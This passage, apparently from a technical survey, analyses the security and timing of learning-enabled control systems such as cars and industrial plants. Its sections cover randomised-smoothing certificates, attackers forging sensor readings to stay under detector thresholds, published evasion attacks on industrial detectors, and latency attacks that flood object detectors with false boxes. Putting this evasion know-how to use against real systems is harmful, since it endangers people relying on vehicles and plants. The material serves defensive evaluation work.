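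The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how many attempts are allowed. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that produce written reasoning, counts an attack on a fixed input as a success if any one of several altered versions works. If each version had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker with 20 versions would succeed 64% of the time. This measure is fair for an attacker who can practise in private, but it overstates the success rate of one who gets a single chance at a passing car.

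Both measures also depend on the strength of the attack. If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked effective. Testing an attack on a stand-in for the target can instead make the target look less robust than it is. In *FASER-IN*, an attack on an industrial intrusion detector succeeded 70% of the time against the attacker's imitation of the detector and 57% against the detector itself.

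### The certificate from randomised smoothing

A certified radius does not depend on any particular attack. It is a distance *R* such that no change to the input smaller than *R* can alter the output. The verification tools described earlier can certify small networks. For large ones, engineers can use randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues proposed as a provable defence and for which Cohen and colleagues later proved a larger certified radius. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

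Suppose a network chooses between two labels, "pedestrian" and "clear road", and labels a noisy copy of an image "pedestrian" with probability *p*, greater than a half. An attacker who changes the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. Nobody knows how the network labels each point in the cloud, so the certificate has to allow for the worst arrangement. In that arrangement, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the two labels. The "pedestrian" points lie on the side the cloud is moving away from, where the move removes the most probability.

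A share *p* of the original cloud lies on the "pedestrian" side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the centre of the cloud. Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The attack brings the centre closer to the boundary by *r*, which leaves "pedestrian" with a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ).

"Pedestrian" stays the more common label while this exceeds one half, which requires *r* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The certified radius is therefore

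*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

With more than two labels, the second most likely label may start at probability *q* and rise by as much as the same argument allows, so the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)). Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from *p* and *q* alone.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the radius is 0.64. An attacker could change 100 pixel values by up to 16 brightness levels each, out of 255, without changing the label. In practice, engineers have to estimate *p* by sampling. If all of 100 noisy copies are labelled "pedestrian", they can claim with 95% confidence only that *p* is at least 0.97, which gives a radius of 0.94. A larger radius needs more samples, each of which requires another run of the network.

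More noise raises the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled out to a radius of 0.5, while ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3 they needed four times the noise, and the certified share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%. These results are from 2019, and later methods may do better.

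Even a radius of 3 is small compared with the change a printed patch makes. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels in a colour image covers 7,500 values, and changing each by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 43. The certificate covers faint changes spread over an image, and an attacker generally needs access to the model's inputs to make them. It gives almost no protection against a physical patch such as a sticker on a lamp post.

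### Measuring the whole loop

Many systems have a detector that compares sensor readings with a plant model's predictions. Its detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack. Engineers also need to know how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

Suppose a car measures the distance to an obstacle ten times a second. The detector predicts each reading from the previous one and the car's speed, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.5 metres. An attacker who can rewrite the readings sets each one slightly less than 0.5 metres above the prediction. Because the next prediction starts from the forged reading, the error grows by almost 5 metres per second, and after four seconds the car's estimate is nearly 20 metres too long. The detector is working as designed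 but never raises an alarm, so the detection delay is infinite.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 metres slows the attacker to 3 metres per second. But if normal differences are random with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, false alarms rise from about one every two days to about 97 an hour. A detector that added up the differences over time would catch this attack sooner, but a well-informed attacker would then choose a different one. Even a finite detection delay can be too long for the plant. For example, an alarm after one second is too late for a car that must start braking within 0.75 seconds.

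Published detector results often leave these quantities out. Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024), in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, tested a neural-network detector on a simulated town water supply with 39 sensors and actuators. The detector wrongly flagged between 3% and 9% of normal samples. For a car that takes ten samples a second, 3% would mean more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Their main measure is recall, the share of samples during an attack that the detector flags. When an attacker held a valve open for 94 hours, recall was 25%, so the first alarm could have come in the first hour or after nearly three days.

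Two simulated drives may differ even without an attack, so a security measure for driving systems has to separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation. *ReasonBreak* therefore subtracts normal drift in its closed-loop tests and counts a success only if the excess deviation, averaged over several consecutive steps, stays above a threshold. Collision counts can also miss a successful attack, because a hijacked car that obeys every traffic law would score well on most measures of safety. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker tries to steer a car to a destination the attacker has chosen while it appears to drive normally, so the paper measures how often the hijack succeeds and counts traffic violations separately.

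### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

With enough sensors, a system can work out its true state even when an attacker controls some of them. Shoukry and Tabuada model the plant with linear equations,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *a*(*t*),

where *x* is the state, *u* the control input, *y* the sensor readings and *a* the attacker's changes. At most *s* sensors are under attack, always from the same set, but the changes to them can be of any size and follow any pattern. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that exact recovery is possible if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2*s* sensors.

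Suppose a car has two sensors that measure its distance from a wall and one that measures its speed, and an attacker controls one of the three. One distance sensor reports 40 metres and the other 25, but both readings fall at the rate the speed sensor gives, so there is no way to tell which distance is right. The condition fails because removing both distance sensors leaves only speed, which is not enough to determine position. Replacing the speed sensor with a third distance sensor solves the problem. Any one of the three would then be enough to determine both distance and speed, and the forged sensor could be identified because the other two would agree.

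The proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose two different states each fit the same readings, if each state is allowed its own set of *s* corrupt sensors. Together, the two sets contain at most 2*s* sensors. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted in both cases but cannot distinguish the two states, so the system is not observable without those 2*s* sensors. Conversely, if removing some 2*s* sensors leaves two states indistinguishable, an attacker can forge the readings of half of those sensors to match the wrong state. The readings then fit both states equally well. Therefore, no method can guarantee recovery once an attacker controls half of the sensors.

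*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to corrupted actuators and shows that a system that can recover its state can also identify the attack. Checking the condition can be laborious because, with 20 sensors and *s* = 3, there are 38,760 sets of six sensors to remove. The theorem also assumes an exact linear model, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) claims error-free recovery only for systems without noise.

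For a learning-enabled system, the weakest point is probably the choice of *s*, the assumed maximum number of corrupted sensors. A single adversarial patch may fool three cameras that feed copies of the same network, even though they count as three sensors. The theorem allows corrupted sensors to cooperate, according to *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021), but it does not cover cases where more than *s* sensors are corrupted.

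### How well laboratory attacks predict field risk

Researchers usually test attacks on industrial detectors by editing recorded data. Erba and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker powers no attacker has in a working plant. Many detectors judge each reading together with the readings just before it. An attacker editing a recording can adjust earlier readings to suit later ones, but doing so in a working plant would require knowing future readings or changing values already in the plant's database. Some attacks also require data recorded during previous attacks, and collecting it would have set off the alarm.

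Erba and colleagues then carried out the 25 attacks that seemed feasible on a simulated water supply with an emulated network. The results for two of the physical attacks show how the concealment methods compared.

| Concealment | Recall when a forged reading drains a tank | Recall when an open valve overflows a tank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| Replaying old sensor values | 85% | 32% |
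| Replaying whole network messages | 85% | 5% |
| Values generated by a neural network | 80% | 11% |

Replaying old values made the overflow easier to detect because those values did not fit the other readings. Replaying whole messages caused a software error that froze some values and accidentally hid the overflow best of all. Practical constraints therefore made the outcome less predictable but did not always help the defender. The simulation also paused while the attacker's neural network computed its values, so these tests do not show whether the network would be fast enough in real time. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that earlier attacks of this kind ran in real time on an industrial testbed.

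That paper also describes two earlier results that seem to conflict. In one, replay worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the monitored values. In the other, an attacker hid real attacks on a water-treatment system by changing an average of 2.87 sensors out of 12. The two studies used different detectors, and Erba and colleagues note that the second assumes an attacker with an accurate model of the physical process. An attacker with less knowledge would presumably need to change more sensors. Designing an attack for its setting can also make it more effective. *FEVA-ICS* (2026) found that an attack built to keep industrial readings physically plausible beat general-purpose methods borrowed from other fields.

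Attacks on cars can be much less effective against commercial systems than in the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but this did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent recognition in every image. An attack that works on 90% of images, independently, would hide the sign through 20 images only 12% of the time.

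Even when the average attack success rate is low, one attack may work every time on a particular car, and an attacker can choose that attack. Some systems also gain no protection from processing a long series of images. In the simulated drives in *AD²*, disturbing only some of the images degraded the driving significantly.

### Why an attack has no failure rate

The earlier calculation of failure-free trials assumed that future conditions would resemble the tests, but an attacker has reason to make them different. Suppose a sticker has 40 squares, each black or white, and just one of the trillion or so possible patterns makes a network miss a pedestrian. Engineers who try three billion random patterns will almost certainly find no failure, and can claim with 95% confidence that a random pattern causes a failure less than once in a billion times. That claim is correct, but an attacker who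 has found the pattern can cause the failure on every attempt.

Redundancy loses some of its value for the same reason. An attacker who can disable two safeguards may make them fail at the same moment, even if they rarely fail together by chance. The chance of an attack also depends on who wants to attack, what they know and what they expect to gain, and it can change suddenly when someone publishes a method. Past incidents can give a rough frequency for common crimes such as car theft, where many thieves behave in similar ways. They are little help in estimating how likely the first attack of a new kind is on a particular fleet.

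Security guarantees therefore usually take a different form from the statistical ones. Instead of Pr[property holds] ≥ 1 − α, an engineer tries to show that

the property holds for every attack in a set 𝒜,

where the attacker model defines 𝒜. The smoothing certificate has this form, with 𝒜 as all changes smaller than *R*, though sampling adds a small chance that the certificate itself is wrong. So does the sensor condition, with 𝒜 as all changes to at most *s* sensors. Whether a real attacker will stay within 𝒜 is a matter of judgement, and no number of test drives can settle it.

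## How timing is specified and measured

A timing requirement can be as short as "start braking within 0.75 seconds". Showing that a car meets it takes more care, because the measured delay depends on when the measurement starts and what else the computer is doing.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose a car's camera takes a picture every 100 milliseconds. The picture needs 15 milliseconds to reach the computer, where it waits up to 10 milliseconds for another program to finish. The neural network then runs for 30 milliseconds, and the controller takes 5 more to compute a braking command.

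| Measure | Meaning | In this example, with the full wait |
|---|---|---|
| Execution time | How long the code itself runs, without waiting or interruptions | 30 ms for the network |
| Response time | From the moment a task is ready to run until it finishes | 40 ms for the network |
| End-to-end latency | From a physical event, or its measurement, to the resulting command | 60 ms from the picture |
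| Jitter | Variation in a delay from cycle to cycle | 10 ms, if the wait is sometimes zero |
| Age of data | Time since the measurement behind the command now in force | 60 to 160 ms |

The brakes apply each command until the next one arrives 100 milliseconds later, so the data behind the command keep getting older until then. The measured delay also depends on where measurement starts. A pedestrian who steps out just after the camera takes a picture first appears in the next picture, so the command comes about 160 milliseconds after the step.

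The choice of timing measure can change whether a system is judged to meet its deadline. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed five driving models on the computer of a parked vehicle, against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. With the vehicle's normal driving software running, two models missed the deadline on their networks' computing time alone, and four missed it on end-to-end latency. When display tools and camera compression were also running, three missed it on computing time alone. Laboratory measurements had not predicted these results well. For three of the models, latency on one computer did not predict latency on another with the same graphics processor.

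### How delay causes harm

A car travelling at speed *v* covers *vt* metres during a delay *t* before its brakes act. With brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, its total stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

For the car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 20 metres per second, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 2 metres to the stopping distance. If the car had exactly enough room to stop without the extra delay, it now hits the obstacle with 2 metres of braking left, at a speed of √(2 × 8 × 2), or 5.7 metres per second (about 20 kilometres an hour). Each further 100 milliseconds adds less to the impact speed, with the second raising it to 8 metres per second.

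Delay causes a different problem when a controller makes continual corrections. Suppose a car is 1 metre to the right of the centre of its lane, and in each cycle the controller moves it sideways by 1.2 times the measured offset. With an up-to-date measurement, the car overshoots to 0.2 metres left of centre, then 0.04 metres right, and soon settles. If each measurement is one cycle old, the offset follows

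*x*(*n* + 1) = *x*(*n*) − 1.2 *x*(*n* − 1).

The car now swings 1.4 metres left, then 1.9 right, then 2.6 left, and the swings keep growing because the controller is correcting an offset the car no longer has.

The car settles for any correction factor between 0 and 2 if the measurement is up to date, but the factor must be below 1 if the measurement is one cycle old. A factor of 0.5 would work, but the car would return more slowly after a gust of wind. Engineers therefore have to choose a gentler controller when there is a delay. If the controller instead corrects continuously, at a speed of *k* times the offset measured *τ* seconds earlier, the car settles only when *kτ* < π/2. For *k* = 5 per second, the delay must be under 0.31 seconds. Engineers usually express the tolerable delay as a phase margin, which is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, measured as an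 angle at the frequency *ω* where the loop's gain is one. A delay of *τ* reduces the margin by *ωτ*.

A constant delay is easier to handle than a varying one, because engineers can account for it in the design. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli et al., 2026) describes one way to make the delay constant, called logical execution time. The system holds each new command until the start of the next cycle, even if the computation finishes early. This removes the variation in delay, known as jitter, as long as the computation always fits within one cycle, but every command then has the longest delay allowed.

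### Observed maximum, probabilistic bound and proof

A worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a piece of code can run on given hardware. To prove one, analysts must account for every path through the program and every delay the processor's caches, pipelines and memory can cause. Many engineers instead time the code repeatedly and report the longest run, which does not prove an upper bound.

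Suppose they time 50,000 runs at ten a second, which takes 83 minutes. If conditions stay the same, the longest run among these and the next 50,000 is equally likely to fall in either batch, so there is an even chance that the next 83 minutes will include a longer run than any seen so far.

A program's longest running time may be much longer than tests suggest. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports 50,000 timed runs of each of five image-recognition networks while other programs kept the computer busy. One network had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 98 milliseconds. An engineer who had stopped testing before that run might have allowed only a few milliseconds for the network to finish.

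A probabilistic bound limits how often a run may exceed a given time. By the earlier calculation for failure-free trials, 50,000 runs without a missed deadline show with 95% confidence that fewer than six runs in 100,000 are late. At ten runs a second, that still allows one late run every 28 minutes on average. To make claims about rarer delays, analysts can fit a statistical distribution to the slowest runs and extrapolate. But slow runs often come in bursts, which breaks the assumption that runs are independent, and the result can also be invalidated if another program runs in deployment that was not running during the tests.

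"Guaranteed" sometimes means only that no run was late in testing. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, raise the rate at which a network must process images until a run is late, then accept the highest rate at which no run is late in three batches of 1,000. They call the corresponding time the "maximum guaranteed inference latency". Seeing no late runs in 3,000 shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 1,000 is late. At 61 images a second, that could mean a late run about every 16 seconds.

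Proved bounds, by contrast, can be too high. Xu and colleagues point out that modern hardware makes a tight bound hard to find, and that a cautious one reserves time for events that almost never happen. Reserving 98 milliseconds for a network that usually needs less than one would leave the processor idle for about 99% of that time.

### Response-time analysis

Even with a proved execution time for every task, engineers still have to work out how long a task may wait when several share a processor. Response-time analysis does this for tasks with fixed priorities, where a more important task interrupts a less important one as soon as it is ready. The worst-case response time *R* of a task satisfies

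*R* = *C* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ,

where *C* is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every higher-priority task *j*, which runs for up to *C*ⱼ once every *T*ⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ is the number of times that task *j* can start before the lower-priority task finishes.

Suppose a motor controller runs for 1 millisecond every 4, a brake monitor for 2 every 6, and a small neural network for 3 every 12. The motor controller has the highest priority and the network the lowest. Because *R* appears on both sides of the equation, the calculation starts with *R* = 3, the network's own run time, and repeats until *R* stops changing.

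| *R* tried (ms) | Motor controller (ms) | Brake monitor (ms) | Network (ms) | New *R* (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 × 1 | 1 × 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 3 | 10 |

The network always finishes within 10 milliseconds, which is 2 milliseconds before its next run is due. The worst case occurs when all three tasks become ready at the same time, and the network then has to run in three separate pieces of 1 millisecond each.

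A small increase in a high-priority task's execution time can delay lower-priority tasks by more than the increase itself. If the motor controller takes 1.1 milliseconds instead of 1, the network's response time rises by 0.3 milliseconds, because the motor controller interrupts it three times. Late starts of a high-priority task can also lengthen the response times of lower-priority tasks. *Exact Polynomial Time Algorithm for the Response Time Analysis of Harmonic Tasks* (2019) uses a version of the equation for tasks that may start late, with ⌈(*R* + *J*ⱼ)/*T*ⱼ⌉ in place of ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉, where *J*ⱼ is the greatest lateness. If the motor controller can start up to 2.5 milliseconds late, runs that start on time can follow soon after a late one. A fourth run then delays the network, which finishes after 11 milliseconds.

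### When a system can miss a deadline

Many controllers can tolerate an occasional missed deadline. A weakly hard constraint allows at most *m* misses in any *k* consecutive runs (some papers count the deadlines met instead). According to *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking such systems, this still allows firm guarantees about safety, whereas a "soft" deadline sets no limit on misses. Limiting only the average is not enough, because a system that misses 20% of its deadlines could miss 20 in a row out of every 100. At ten cycles a second, that means two seconds without a new command. A limit of two misses in any ten consecutive runs allows the same average but never more than two misses in a row.

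The designer must also decide what the system does when a computation misses its deadline. Xu and colleagues describe systems that hold the last command and others that set the command to zero. The system can either let the late computation continue and skip the next one, or stop it at once.

The effect of a missed deadline depends on what the plant is doing. On a straight road, holding the last steering command for an extra tenth of a second changes almost nothing. But suppose a car swerving around an obstacle is accelerating sideways at 4 metres per second squared and must now accelerate equally hard the other way to straighten up. If it holds the old command for an extra tenth of a second, its sideways speed will be wrong by 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 metres per second. Unless later commands correct this, the car will be 0.8 metres out of position a second later. A weakly hard constraint counts both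 misses the same, so it is little evidence of safety without a model of the plant.

Xu and colleagues do this by comparing the plant's path with the path it would follow if it met every deadline. The system is safe if the greatest distance between the two stays below a limit for every permitted pattern of misses. Over 100 cycles there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one, so their methods calculate with sets of states, as in closed-loop reachability. One method keeps a separate set for each number of consecutive misses so far. A simpler one ignores this history and allows any outcome in any cycle, which makes the calculated sets larger than necessary.

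*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) analyses whether a linear control loop stays stable when it misses some deadlines. Each cycle multiplies the state by one matrix after a met deadline and by another after a miss. The loop is stable if the highest long-run growth factor per cycle, across all permitted sequences of met and missed deadlines, is below 1. Stability is weaker than safety, however. Xu and colleagues note that a car can swerve out of its lane before eventually returning to it.

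### Why inference time varies on a graphics processor

Many networks do the same arithmetic for every image, but their running times can still vary. *FALCON* (2026) ran a network on one fixed input 100,000 times on an otherwise idle consumer graphics card. The slowest run took 2.75 times as long as the median. Since the input never changed, the variation must have come from the computer.

Much of the delay can come from the host, the ordinary processor that manages the graphics processor. Sinha and colleagues explain that the host usually receives each image, sends the work to the graphics processor, waits for the result and passes it on. The operating system can delay any of these steps. They had reserved a processor core for their program, but one run still took 98 milliseconds because the program shared memory and driver software with everything else on the machine.

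Run times vary more when other programs share the graphics processor. In *FALCON*, one card's slowest run took 1.07 times as long as its median run when the card was otherwise idle, and 2.13 times as long when an unrelated program shared it. Power settings also affect this ratio of slowest to median. On a small computer designed for robots, it ranged from 1.1 to 4.4 across power settings and repeated tests.

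For some networks, processing time also depends on the image. A two-stage object detector first proposes regions that may contain an object and then examines each one, so a crowded street can take longer than an empty one. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) reports that processing times vary more for these detectors than for one-stage designs. Attackers can exploit this dependence by crafting images that take unusually long to process. The paper also reports a test in which three networks ran on three separate graphics cards and their results were merged. The merging delay was much larger than the combined variation in the individual networks' processing times, partly because merging has to wait for the slowest network.

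### Deadlines in a fusion experiment

An engineer can sometimes remove most of the delay without changing the network or the hardware. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, tested networks on the control computers of DIII-D, a fusion experiment in the United States. One network had to respond 1,000 times a second for 20 seconds, a total of 20,000 deadlines. With four other programs busy on the same processor core, it missed 19,935 of them, and its slowest response took 10.7 seconds. With real-time priority, it missed none, and its slowest response took 0.34 milliseconds.

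With only one competing program, the network met every deadline even without priority. The network needs about a third of the core's time. If the operating system divides the core equally, one competitor leaves the network half, which is enough, but four leave it only a fifth, so unfinished runs pile up. This probably explains the sudden collapse. Moving the network to a graphics processor hardly helped. It still missed 18,937 deadlines because the same core had to start each run and wait for the result.

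Real-time priority did not reduce the network's accuracy or speed, although the other programs presumably got less time to run. The experiment ran on the real control computers, but with random numbers as inputs and without controlling a plasma.

Priorities did not work as well on the graphics processor, because it doesn't interrupt work it has already started. When Chen and colleagues ran all their networks on one graphics processor, the networks missed 39,321 deadlines over three runs, even with priorities. Merging the networks that run at the same rate into one program eliminated the misses. But the smallest network's 99th-percentile response time was then 823 microseconds, up from 28 when it ran alone. That meets a one-millisecond deadline but is about four times the 200 microseconds budgeted for its task.

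Putting each network on the hardware that runs it fastest caused one of the large networks to miss 112 of 36,000 deadlines. It had missed none when the small networks kept the graphics processor busy. With the small networks moved to an ordinary processor core, the graphics processor was idle between bursts of work and lowered its clock speed. On a single ordinary core, adding up the run times measured separately for the networks ahead in the queue predicted each small network's response time to within 20%. Tests of one network at a time are therefore a much better guide to timing on an ordinary core than on a shared graphics processor.

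### Bypassing the host

In a design by Sinha and colleagues, who all work for the chip maker NVIDIA, the host starts a program on the graphics processor once. The graphics processor then checks for new images, processes them and sends the output without the host. To measure the total delay, they flashed a light in front of a camera and timed how long the flash took to appear on a screen.

| Arrangement | Average (ms) | Longest observed (ms) | Jitter: longest minus shortest (ms) |
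|---|---|---|---|
| Host handles images and control | 24 | 35 | 22 |
| Images go directly to graphics memory, host keeps control | 16.2 | 18.83 | 4.83 |
| Graphics processor handles both | 12.81 | 13.35 | 0.66 |

The new design reduced jitter by a factor of seven compared with the better of the two conventional arrangements. The paper also reports a 170-fold reduction, but only for the software processing, which accounted for 0.3 of the 12.81 milliseconds of delay. Nearly all the delay came from other sources, such as the camera and the screen.

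The benefit was greatest on a busy computer. For the five image-recognition networks, jitter stayed between 9 and 86 microseconds, compared with 1 to 98 milliseconds under host control. On a quiet computer, the slowest runs were similar in both designs. The design needs fixed memory, a fixed clock speed and a reserved share of the graphics processor. Programs can still slow each other through the graphics processor's cache and memory. The results are the longest times observed on hardware, so they do not prove the worst case.

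### Dividing a graphics processor

Engineers can also give each network its own part of the graphics processor. Martín and colleagues tested this by running one network at its highest sustainable rate while increasing the load from a second. They used an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that can divide both its computing units and its memory. When the first network was medium-sized, it was almost never late. A large network was occasionally late at high rates, so the isolation was not complete.

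Partitioning lowered the maximum number of images some networks could process per second. On the A100, one medium-sized network fell from 95 images a second on the whole chip to 76 on its partition, while the two largest networks did not slow down. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras, another medium-sized network fell from 58 images a second to 35 when limited to half the computing units.

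The Orin Nano's partitions also failed to isolate the networks. The partitions divide only the board's computing units, but the immediate cause of the failure seems to have been power. Two networks running together drew about 20 watts, the board's limit, and the board's clock speed dropped to about half. On a larger board with a 50-watt limit, the same number of computing units per network gave almost ideal isolation. An engineer who reserves computing units for a safety-critical network may therefore have to reserve power as well.

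### Correct but late on a medical processor

A network can become too slow without becoming less accurate. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran the same image-recognition network in two ways on one Jetson Orin Nano Super, a board whose CPU and GPU share memory. The network had to produce ten results a second, so each had a deadline of 100 milliseconds. Swami then loaded the board with other computing, memory, storage and wireless tasks.

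On the CPU, the average run time rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, and one run in 100 took at least 165 milliseconds. On the GPU, run times hardly changed, and 99% stayed below 11 milliseconds. The outputs remained stable on both, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test.

Average times would also have hidden the problem at lower loads. With other programs using a quarter of the ordinary processor's capacity, the network averaged 33 milliseconds, well within its deadline, but one run in 100 took at least 111 milliseconds.

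Swami attributes the difference to the separation between the two processors, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot establish this because the two versions also used different software and number formats. The graphics processor kept its speed even with four other networks running on it, which seems to conflict with the interference that Chen and colleagues found. The likely reason is the light workload, since one small network producing ten results a second leaves most of the processor's time free. Martín and colleagues also found little interference between small networks. Swami's test did not involve a complete medical device.

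### Processors built for predictable timing

Designers can instead remove the sources of variation from the hardware. In *MultiVic*, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) built a processor whose cores each have a private memory. A separate management core moves data between these memories and the main memory on a schedule fixed before the program starts, so the cores never compete for memory.

They also chose cores without timing anomalies. A timing anomaly occurs when a faster step, such as finding data in a cache, makes the whole program slower. Without these anomalies, analysts can find the worst case for each part separately and combine the results into a safe bound for the whole. Only the main memory has variable timing, and the schedule has to allow for its slowest response.

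The fastest version of MultiVic, with eight cores at 168 megahertz, takes about 4.33 seconds to multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. Kirschner and colleagues do not compare this with a graphics processor, but a test by Sinha and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Their workstation graphics card did three quarters as many multiplications in less than a millisecond, which makes it over 3,000 times faster. Much of that gap is unrelated to predictability, since MultiVic is a prototype on a reconfigurable chip with a low clock speed, and the number formats may differ.

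Predictability has drawbacks. The fixed schedule reserves time for slow memory responses that rarely happen. It also suits only networks that move data in the same way for every input, so the processor cannot easily save time by skipping zeros or stopping early on easy images. Kirschner and colleagues tested matrix multiplication, the main operation in many networks, but left tests of a complete network to future work.

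Less drastic designs also reduce variation in run time. *AEG* (2026) runs an existing type of AI accelerator without an operating system. The standard deviation of its run times was 0.03% of the average, compared with 0.63% under the usual software, and its average speed was competitive. *FALCON* used a reconfigurable chip. Its slowest run took 1.045 times as long as the median, but that ratio rose to 1.78 when other programs kept the board's ordinary processor busy.

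## Attacks that work through timing

An attacker can also cause delay through the camera image, by adding detail that makes the perception software do more work. In what researchers call an ideal latency attack, the results arrive too late, but an accuracy check finds nothing wrong because the software still detects every object correctly. A regular schedule can help an attacker in a different way, because the regularity that engineers rely on to analyse it may also make it predictable.

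### How false candidates slow a detector

An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It first discards boxes below a confidence threshold. From the rest, it keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes every box that overlaps it too much. It repeats this with the remaining boxes until it has kept or deleted every one.

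An object detector normally produces a cluster of boxes around a pedestrian, and keeping the best one lets it delete most of the others at once. If no two boxes overlap, it deletes nothing and has to compare every pair, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* boxes. A latency attack therefore alters the image so that the network produces thousands of small, scattered boxes.

The number of false boxes an attack creates is a poor predictor of the delay it causes. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi raised the average number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. This raised the maximum number of pairwise comparisons from 5,050 to about 180 million, a factor of nearly 36,000. The measured time for the comparison step rose only 18-fold, from 1.7 to 30.7 milliseconds, because a graphics processor makes many comparisons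 at once.

### The claimed slowdowns

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) created a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They report that it made each frame take longer to process while the detector still found the original objects. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead altered each image separately. Their attack made the widely used detector YOLOv5 take up to ten times as long per image on an NVIDIA NX, a small board for robots and cameras.

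Later attacks also slowed the tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. SlowTrack made tracking 454 times slower on average and the whole camera pipeline 28 times slower. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, it caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. SlowPerception used a projector to put its pattern into the scene. Its reported average latency was 2.5 seconds in physical tests, and its reported collision rate was 97% in simulation.

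Groundswell, a 2026 attack by Xia and colleagues, fills the top and bottom of the image with false boxes. It leaves the middle alone because most cars and pedestrians appear there. Xia and colleagues tested it only on digital images, and also ran Phantom Sponges on the same hardware.

| Attack | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | 15.2 to 39.8 ms per image, as re-run by Xia and colleagues | YOLOv5, desktop graphics card |
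| *Overload* | Up to 10 times the normal time per image | YOLOv5, NVIDIA NX board |
| SlowTrack | 28 times the normal time for the camera pipeline | Altered images, with crashes in a simulator |
| SlowPerception | 2.5 seconds on average | Projector, with collisions in a simulator |
| Groundswell | 15.2 to 41.4 ms per image | YOLOv5, desktop graphics card |

These results would have very different consequences on the road. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 50 metres in 2.5 seconds but about half a metre in the 26 milliseconds that Groundswell adds.

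A small delay in processing each picture can build up. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If the software takes 41.4 milliseconds and processes every picture in order, it will finish ten seconds of video 2.4 seconds late. If it always skips to the newest picture, the delay stays below a tenth of a second.

The strongest attacks also failed to preserve the detector's accuracy. At full strength, Groundswell kept only 18% of the detector's original detections. No attack that Xia and colleagues tested made the detector miss their 30-millisecond deadline while keeping more than half of the original detections. A monitor that looked for a sudden loss of known objects would probably have flagged the attacks that caused a missed deadline.

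### Why the EVADE evaluation found so little delay

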